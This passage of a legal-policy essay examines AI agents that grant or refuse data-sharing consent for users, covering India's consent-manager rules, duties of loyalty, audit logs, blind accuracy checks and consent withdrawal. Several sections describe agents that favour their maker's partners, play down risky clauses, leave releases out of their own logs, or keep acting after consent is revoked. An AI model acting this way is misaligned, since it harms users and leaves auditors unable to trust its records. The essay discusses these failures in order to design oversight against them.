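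However, the schedule has no rule on who may pay a consent manager. If lenders paid a fee for each consent, the manager would earn more whenever Meera agreed. The general bar on conflicts might cover such a fee, but the examples given concern the interests of the manager's directors and senior staff. Charging lenders the same fee whether she agrees or refuses would remove most of the manager's incentive to get her to agree.

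### Whether a blind intermediary can judge the user's interests

The manager can read the lender's request but not Meera's bank records. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require each request to come with a notice that itemises the data and states the purpose. The manager must keep these notices, and a record of every consent the person gave, denied or withdrew, for at least seven years.

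So the manager can judge whether a request is excessive, but not how much a particular disclosure would reveal. It could know that this lender wants twelve months of records, that other lenders ask for six, and that Meera refused a similar request in March, but not that the records name her therapist.

A consent manager can often help by judging the request alone. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that also asks for the user's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide its service. A manager could similarly warn Meera that the extra six months are unnecessary, without reading her bank statements. But to judge whether the loan is worth sharing the data, it would need facts about her job and finances that only she can supply.

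The law probably does not expect the manager to make such judgements. Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) describes a manager that relays requests and records the person's choices. Bisani, in *India's Consent Manager Framework*, describes one that "brokers consent" for the individual, which suggests a more active role. The schedule favours the narrower reading, because it requires the manager to "enable" a person to give consent, so the person still gives it.

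On that reading, a consent manager is a messenger that owes a duty of loyalty. The duty still matters, because a messenger decides how to word a summary and how easy it is to find the button for withdrawing consent. A loyal manager would not shorten "monthly access for a year" to "account verification" to please a lender. It might also have to tell Meera that other lenders ask for less, since fiduciaries generally have to disclose facts material to the principal's decision. The rules do not define "fiduciary capacity", so it is unclear whether the duty extends that far.

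### Whether the manager may rely on an outside AI agent

The ban on sub-contracting covers the manager's own obligations, so its effect depends on who brings in the agent:

- The manager hires an AI company to handle requests and keep the records. The AI company would then be performing the manager's obligations, which the ban appears to forbid. The unofficial commentary on DPDP Wiki, which a compliance vendor runs, reaches the same conclusion about outsourcing consent tracking.
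- The manager runs a licensed AI model on its own servers, for instance to translate notices. This is probably allowed, because the manager still does the work and the model is a tool. If it sends requests to another company's model and lets that model decide how to handle them, the arrangement looks more like sub-contracting.
- Meera uses her own agent, which logs in to the manager's platform for her. The ban does not apply, because she has delegated the decision and the manager has delegated nothing.

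If Meera brings her own agent, the consent manager that relays her "yes" would owe her a duty of loyalty. The company that provides the agent might owe her little beyond its terms of service, even though its software made the decision.

The agent's maker could register as a consent manager, but few makers would qualify. The applicant must be an Indian company with no conflicts of interest with the companies that use the data. It must also be unable to read the data, but many agents send their users' messages and documents to the maker's servers. An agent that ran entirely on Meera's phone might meet that last requirement.

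The Act recognises some human surrogates by counting a child's parents, or the lawful guardian of a person with a disability, as the data principal. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports a government order that clarifies consent for both groups. Nothing comparable covers software that acts for a competent adult.

### A regulator without members

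India is bringing the law into force in three stages.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The provisions that establish the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to investigate breaches of registration conditions |
| 13 May 2027 | The right to consent through a manager, the manager's statutory duty to act for the user, users' complaints, and fines |

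On 14 November 2026 the ministry opened an online portal for applications. According to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), applicants must be companies incorporated in India with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees and enough technical and operational capacity.

The Board, which must decide on the applications, had no members. The ministry had invited candidates for the posts of chairperson and four members on 6 May. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) cites an official who said that the appointments were still not final on 14 November. Meanwhile, courts had been referring litigants to the Board, as Chaudhary pointed out in August in *India's Data Protection Board* (2026).

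A manager that registers before May 2027 will already be subject to the First Schedule, because the rule that imposes it took effect with registration. But until May 2027, users cannot complain to the Board about a manager, and the Board cannot fine one. The Board can only issue directions, or suspend or cancel the registration, and it needs members before it can use these powers.

From May, the Board can fine a manager up to 500 million rupees for a significant breach. The money goes to the government, and the Act bars civil courts from hearing matters the Board can decide. If a manager profited by favoring a lender over Meera, she could complain, but she probably could not recover the profits or get compensation. In *Keech*, by contrast, the trustee's gains went to the child. When it sets a fine, the Board must consider any gain the manager made, so the law may still deter disloyalty even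 though it does little for the victim.

### Two sets of rules for financial data

AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India’s DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) explains that consent managers build on the design of account aggregators. Both are data-blind, meaning they cannot read the data that passes through them, but they have different regulators, and it is unclear whether an aggregator must also register as a consent manager. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) compares the two to guards with different qualifications at separate entrances to the same vault.

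A prize-winning student essay published by SCC Online in June 2026 describes the practical problems. Aggregators must follow detailed technical specifications, while consent managers have only a general requirement to be interoperable. Either regulator, or both, might act on the same breach. The essay puts the central bank's maximum fine at 2.5 million rupees, one two-hundredth of the Board's. It proposes treating aggregators as registered consent managers within their own field, creating a common consent record, and having the two regulators investigate jointly and impose a single penalty.

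The essay assumes that anyone who lets users manage consent must register, but the Act is less clear. It requires every consent manager to register, yet defines a consent manager as someone who is registered. An unregistered aggregator could argue that it isn't one. The Act prevails over other laws if they conflict, but that doesn't settle the question, because a company can often comply with both.

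Meera's aggregator, the company that carries her bank records, owes her an express fiduciary duty if it registers as a consent manager. Otherwise she relies on the central bank's directions, which guard against conflicts of interest partly by forbidding aggregators to run any other business. An aggregator with a bank among its shareholders might find the rules for consent managers harder to satisfy.

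### When an agent's maker has other interests

In the United States, *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy consumer agents. Its main example is Amazon, which in April 2025 introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. The agent later became part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's full shopping history. Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in its app, record what they buy from competitors and favour its advertisers. It does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. The brief shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers but does not measure whether it does so.

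Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosing such conflicts is enough. Disclosure helps people who have the time and skill to assess it and somewhere else to go. An agent's user also may not see the options the agent rejected, and may have let it accept terms and conditions without asking. The brief therefore proposes four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
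2. Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The duty of loyalty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues think American courts are unlikely to impose it without a statute, since agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to legislate, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance.

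Under a duty of loyalty, the maker of Meera's agent would have to disclose the lender's commission and could not send her to a worse lender to earn it. The maker could not sell what it learned from her bank statements, and might have to ask her before sending them. The exception for informed consent is the weak point, because it relies on users reading another request. Meera's agent should not answer that request for her, because its maker is the one asking, and an agent should never accept its own maker's terms on a user's behalf.

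Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would set up a registry of trusted agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It would also prohibit conduct that benefits an agent "to the detriment of the user". This standard appears weaker than the traditional duty of loyalty, which a fiduciary can breach without harming anyone. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on information learned from a client.

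In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Pasquale and Carter consider who would build consent agents. They imagine that courts stop enforcing unread privacy terms, so companies need real agreement from their customers. Most customers still would not read even short terms and would leave them to an agent.

Companies that depend on personal data would then have a reason to build lenient agents and work together to promote them. Those that run app stores could rank strict agents lower. An agent could play down a risky clause in its summary, or collect data on the pretext of needing it to explain the terms. Pasquale and Carter call this the "NetChoice" approach, after a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta.

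The article's evidence is an analogy with search engines, which at first clearly separated advertisements from other results and later made them harder to tell apart. The article is a forecast and does not identify any consent agent that works this way. But the forecast is plausible, because it depends only on companies pursuing the interests they already have.

### Whether competition or certification would be enough

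One reply is that users would abandon a biased agent, especially if a trusted organisation such as Consumer Reports offered a better one. Pasquale and Carter list this among the possible responses but do not test it. It also depends on users noticing the bias.

Suppose an agent approves 80% of requests from strangers and 82% of those from its maker's business partners. If a user gets 25 requests of each kind a year, the bias produces one extra approval every two years. Across ten million users, it produces five million extra approvals a year. A standard statistical test would need about 6,000 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a single user would take about 240 years to receive that many.

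An outside tester could check in days whether an agent favours its maker's partners, by sending it thousands of otherwise identical requests, half of them in the partners' names. Competition would work better if consumer organisations ran such tests and published the results.

The other common proposal is certification, under which governments could license only those agents whose makers prove that they have safeguards against bias. India already requires independent certification of a consent manager's platform. The certificate covers technical standards and the disclosure of owners and managers, but not loyalty, which the manager's own audits must address.

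Privacy seals have a discouraging record. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites certified by the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies has its own conflict of interest.

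The evidence for a legal duty is better, though it concerns human advisers. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, across American states with different rules for brokers. They found that a fiduciary duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. This modest benefit may be smaller for data sharing, because a loss of privacy is harder to measure than a poor return.

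Even perfectly loyal agents could accept deals that are bad for users as a group. Pasquale and Carter imagine a bank that offers customers a small discount for letting its app track what they do in other apps. A loyal agent might accept, because the discount is worth more to its user than keeping her own data private. If millions of agents accept, the bank gets a detailed view of its customers' lives for far less than it is worth. Pasquale and Carter suggest, as a starting point, that companies should have to pay people at least 66% of the value of their data. A single user's agent cannot secure such terms by refusing, because the bank loses almost nothing without her data.

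## Checking the agent's decisions and withdrawing consent

A list of what a lender received does not show Meera why her agent released that information, so the agent's software has to record the basis for each decision when the agent makes it. She can't rely on asking the agent afterwards, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

### What a decision record must hold

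Suppose the lender has asked for its twelve months and the agent has sent six, under the mandate that Meera signed for this loan. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | This lender; twelve months of statements, refreshed monthly for a year; loan application |
| Instruction | Mandate signed on Monday: one copy, up to six months, ask if the lender wants more |
| Other evidence | Her past approvals, and her refusal of a monthly refresh in March |
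| Predicted wish | Would agree to the full request |
| Confidence | 80% |
| Standard applied | Instruction |
| Data released | One copy of six months of statements, Tuesday, 10:14 |

Without the "standard applied" field, an auditor might think the agent had wrongly ignored a fairly confident prediction. Refusals also need records so that auditors can count the wrongful ones.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends different views of the record for different people. Meera would see the main steps. An auditor would also see the software versions and the permissions in force. Meera's sister, whose loan repayments appear in the statements, would see only the action that involved her, the claimed basis for it, the company responsible and how to seek a remedy.

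ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 already provides a standard format for machine-readable consent records and the receipts that companies can exchange, as described in Pandit, Krog and Lindquist's guide. For terms of service, *Anumati* would add an entry for every clause, stating whether the agent understood the clause and whether it disputes it.

A detailed log is also a privacy risk. Jenkins and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. The log should therefore describe the released data and perhaps include a digital fingerprint of the file, but not a second copy of Meera's statements.

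### Whether the record can be trusted

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that someone confirmed an email to a press address in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the auditor must account for every external email using a record that the agent does not write. If a necessary record is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable".

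For Meera, the independent record is her bank's list of what it released. An auditor should look for entries in either that list or the agent's log that are missing from the other, since a release that appears only in the bank's list is one the agent failed to record.

Tamper-proofing does not solve this problem, because a log can lose its newest entries and still pass the check. Many audit logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that changes to earlier entries show. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, crashed a database that confirmed entries before saving them to disk. The log lost seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still passed. A system that saved each record before it answered lost none in 70 runs with various faults, though it sometimes recorded decisions that never reached the agent. A record of a decision to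 release data therefore does not prove that the data was released, which is another reason to check with the bank.

Software can check some rules automatically. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns data protection duties into tests on the log, such as "no processing for marketing without an earlier consent to marketing". Only the application's own consent screen or ledger can create a consent entry. Typing "I already consented yesterday" into the chat doesn't create one, so the test still fails.

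### The blind check

Records show what the agent relied on, but not whether it predicted the user's wishes correctly. For that, somebody has to ask the user without revealing what the agent did:

1. Fix the period, the sample size and the pass mark in advance.
2. Draw a random sample of the requests that the agent decided alone, including its refusals.
3. Put each request to the user afresh, with the full facts about it and a reminder of her circumstances at the time. Hide the agent's answer and what happened afterwards.
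4. Record her answer and how strongly she holds it.
5. Compare the answers, and only then show her the disagreements. If she changes her mind, record that separately and leave the original score alone.

Hiding the answer matters because people readily defend choices they never made. In Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI-written replies and then had to justify their choice. In 200 trials, the page secretly swapped in the reply they had rejected, and they didn't notice in 91% of them. This rate may not apply to consent decisions, since people probably care less about unfamiliar text than about their bank records. But participants in the study by Groschupp and colleagues also adopted the model's answer in about half of their disagreements with it after seeing its reasons.

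Asking users what they remember choosing would not work well. In one of the experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), participants misremembered 15.3% of their decisions, although each decision had only two options.

### What 85 matches in 100 can show

Suppose Meera's answers match the agent's in 85 of 100 sampled requests. The agent's true accuracy could be higher or lower, because another hundred requests would have given a somewhat different score. The Wilson method, which NIST, the American standards institute, describes in its statistics handbook, gives a range for it:

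(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.85), n is the sample size (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, so an agent that is right 78% of the time could get this score, and so could one that is right 90% of the time.

With 340 matches in 400, the interval narrows to between 81% and 88%, so asking four times as many questions only halves the uncertainty. A tester needs about 900 requests per agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent that matches 85% of the time from one that matches 80% of the time, or fewer if both agents answer the same requests. No user will answer that many. Meera's own check can identify a very bad agent, but finer comparisons require the designer to pool many users' answers.

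One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 answers pooled from 50 people contain less information than 1,000 answers from 1,000 people, and the formula above would give too narrow a range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of AI models and advises against the usual textbook intervals for samples below a few hundred.

A single score also doesn't show which errors the agent made. Suppose Meera would have allowed 80 of the 100 requests and refused 20. The table compares two agents using the earlier weights, which count a wrongful share as ten interruptions and a wrongful refusal as four.

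| | Matches | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful shares | Cost in interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 85 | 12 | 3 | 78 |
| Agent B | 85 | 3 | 12 | 132 |

Agent B released 60% of what the user wanted to withhold, and Agent A released 15%. But Agent A's rate is based on 3 errors in 20, which is very little evidence, and its confidence interval runs from 5% to 36%.

A better design samples the agent's releases and refusals separately and includes more releases than refusals. If a sample of 100 releases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 releases without an error. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue that the margin of error should be judged relative to the rate being estimated. A margin of two percentage points is tolerable for a rate around 85%, but too wide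 to be useful for a rate around 1%.

### A separate test for each standard

The blind check tests whether an agent correctly predicts its user's wishes, so an agent can pass it and still fail another standard, such as loyalty. Suppose Meera would accept either of two lenders, and her agent always picks the one that pays its maker a commission. The agent passes the check because every decision matches her wishes, but it is disloyal because it chooses for its maker's benefit.

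| Standard | Test |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Compare every release with the instruction in force at that moment |
| Predicted choice | Blind check with the user |
| Best interests | Independent reviewers who know her circumstances decide the same requests without seeing the agent's answers |
| Duty of loyalty | Identical requests in the names of the maker's partners and of strangers, plus an audit of who pays the maker |

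The instruction test needs no pass mark because a single release over the limit is a breach. The best-interests test is the weakest because reviewers may disagree about how much privacy a cheaper loan is worth. The designer should measure how often reviewers agree with each other before counting a disagreement with them as the agent's error.

### Withdrawing consent, step by step

Suppose Meera did agree to the monthly refreshes and now wants to stop them. A complete withdrawal has five steps:

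1. Stop the source. She revokes the consent at her bank or account aggregator, and not only in the agent's settings, so the bank will refuse the next refresh whoever asks for it.
2. Stop the agents. The provider cancels her agent's permission and that of every sub-agent, meaning any agent to which hers passed part of the work.
3. Tell the recipients, including any company to which the lender passed the data.
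4. Delete the copies that nobody has a legal reason to keep.
5. Report back. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) would have the system record how long the revocation took to spread, what the agents had done before it arrived, and what exposure remains. It would also report any agent it could not reach.

The European Union's Court of Justice addressed the third step in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21* (CJEU, 2022). A man asked Proximus, a Belgian directory publisher, to stop listing his contact details. It did, but the next automatic update from his telephone company put them back. The court held that Proximus had to notify both the companies that had supplied the data and those that had received it when someone withdrew consent. Where several companies rely on one consent, the person only needs to tell one of them. An agent needs to store the withdrawal itself, because a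 later synchronisation may otherwise restart the sharing unnoticed.

To follow up, Meera needs to know who holds her data. Agence Europe's *CJEU considers that every individual has right to know* reports that the same court confirmed a right to know the actual recipients, in a case against the Austrian postal operator, which had at first mentioned only unnamed "commercial partners". Practice has lagged behind the law. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes online trackers that were not notified when a person withdrew consent and kept processing that person's data.

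It is less clear how thorough deletion must be. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that the French regulator fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts while keeping the data. Sweden's regulator fined Google €7 million in a case where it objected to Google forwarding people's removal requests to the websites concerned. So a withdrawal notice should go to the companies that hold the data under that consent, and include only the personal information they need to act on it.

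### Why a revocation may not reach every agent

An agent may keep acting after the receiver confirms that a revocation has arrived. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) distinguish six stages: the issuer records the revocation, the issuer queues it, the issuer gets an acknowledgement, the receiver stores it, every gateway enforces it, and no further action takes effect. A gateway here is the checkpoint that admits or blocks an agent's calls to a tool.

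Liu and colleagues built a network with two receivers and eight gateways, then cut the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, yet 112 of 225 calls took effect. This share only reflects how many calls they had assigned to the cut-off gateways, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The test does show that a system could report success at the fourth stage while half its gateways still let the agent through. After they restored the link, no further calls succeeded.

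Withdrawing consent also may not stop work that is already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a message waiting in another company's queue can still trigger an action after the user's system has cancelled the task, revoked its token and detected that the program has exited. Zhu and Wang would therefore report the outcome as "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and never treat a timeout as success. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has gone. A permission check at the start of a task catches neither problem, so revocation has to interrupt tasks that are already running.

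Revoking too much is also a risk. Suppose Meera's loan agent and her tax agent both use the same document agent. If withdrawing the loan permission shuts down every agent under the loan agent, her tax return stops too. If the withdrawal applies only within one company, sub-agents at other companies keep running. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes cutting off only agents with no other valid chain of permission. In a replay of recorded workflows, this preserved 320 cases of shared agents that a blanket shutdown would have cut off.

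When someone withdraws two permissions at once, the software has to remove both before applying the rule. If it handles them separately, it finds each time that the other permission still supports the document agent, so it never shuts the agent down.

Short-lived permissions limit the damage from all these failures. If the loan mandate expires on Friday, a sub-agent that misses Wednesday's revocation can act on it for only two more days.

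### What nobody can undo

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent affects only future processing, so earlier processing that was lawful stays lawful. The law may also require the lender to keep some loan records. Deleting data doesn't erase what people have already learned from it. A lender that has seen Meera's salary stop may already have raised her interest rate, and a stranger who has her address can remember it.

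Data is especially hard to recall once it has been used to train an AI model. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that users cannot meaningfully withdraw consent to this use, because the model and its later versions keep using what they learned from the data. An agent should therefore treat permission to train on data as permanent when it decides whether to ask the user. Its withdrawal receipt should list what has stopped, what each recipient says it has deleted, and what cannot be recalled, since "consent withdrawn" alone would mislead the user.

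### Who answers for a wrongful share

The user is usually the first to suffer a loss, because the exposed data are hers and the agent's click may bind her to a contract. She is less likely to be liable under data protection law, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, though not the companies that provide the tools for it.

The agent's provider is therefore the more natural target. If it decides why and how to use her data, it is a "controller" under the GDPR, and Article 82 lets her claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by an infringement. If the agent follows her mandate exactly, the provider can fairly argue that it only carried out instructions. That argument is weaker when the agent releases data based on its own prediction.

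Product liability will provide only limited help. The EU's revised directive treats software as a product and requires no proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but its recitals exclude claims for privacy infringement alone. A European in Matt Robb's position might have had a claim for injury if the stranger in Toronto had attacked him, but not for the disclosure of the address. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

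Since January 2026, a company in California that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. That chatbot acted for the airline, however, and it is harder to determine whose instructions a consumer's own agent was following.

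Recipients have less protection than they may expect because a company must be able to demonstrate any consent it relies on, as Dautlich and Cox (2022) stress in their note on the Proximus case. If Meera's agent exceeded her mandate, the lender cannot demonstrate her consent, even if it reasonably believed the agent was authorised. It can still avoid paying compensation if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm, but this would be difficult if it had asked for twice the records it needed. From May 2027, India's data protection law will also require companies to prove consent.

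It would be sensible to assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the release. The user should be responsible for clear instructions she later regrets, the provider for releases that go beyond her instructions, and the recipient for requesting too much or failing to check limits it could have checked. More than one of them may be at fault. Under Article 82, each company responsible for the harm can owe the user the full amount and then recover a share from the others.

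### Why medical surrogates get more protection

Medical law is more lenient toward people who make mistakes. Under California's Probate Code, a surrogate is not liable for healthcare decisions made in good faith. The Code also protects a doctor who follows the decision of someone the doctor believes in good faith to have authority, a protection that a lender lacks under the GDPR. England's Mental Capacity Act sets a higher standard than good faith, protecting a carer who reasonably believes that the patient lacks capacity and that the care is in the patient's best interests, but not one who is negligent.

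These protections exist because someone has to decide for an unconscious patient, and relatives might refuse if a mistake could ruin them. Little of that applies to an agent's provider, which chose to enter the business, can insure itself, and can usually have its agent ask the user. It can also measure its error rate, which a relative cannot. A company might sincerely believe in a predictor that releases 15% of what users want withheld, so a good-faith standard would excuse nearly everything. English trust law offers a better model, since it holds a trustee who acts in the course of a business to a higher standard of skill than a family friend.

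A narrower protection would still be useful. It would let a provider avoid liability by proving that the agent followed a specific, current instruction and that the agent's maker received no undisclosed benefit from the release. The provider should bear the burden of proof because it keeps the decision records, and it should be liable for the release if it cannot produce them.
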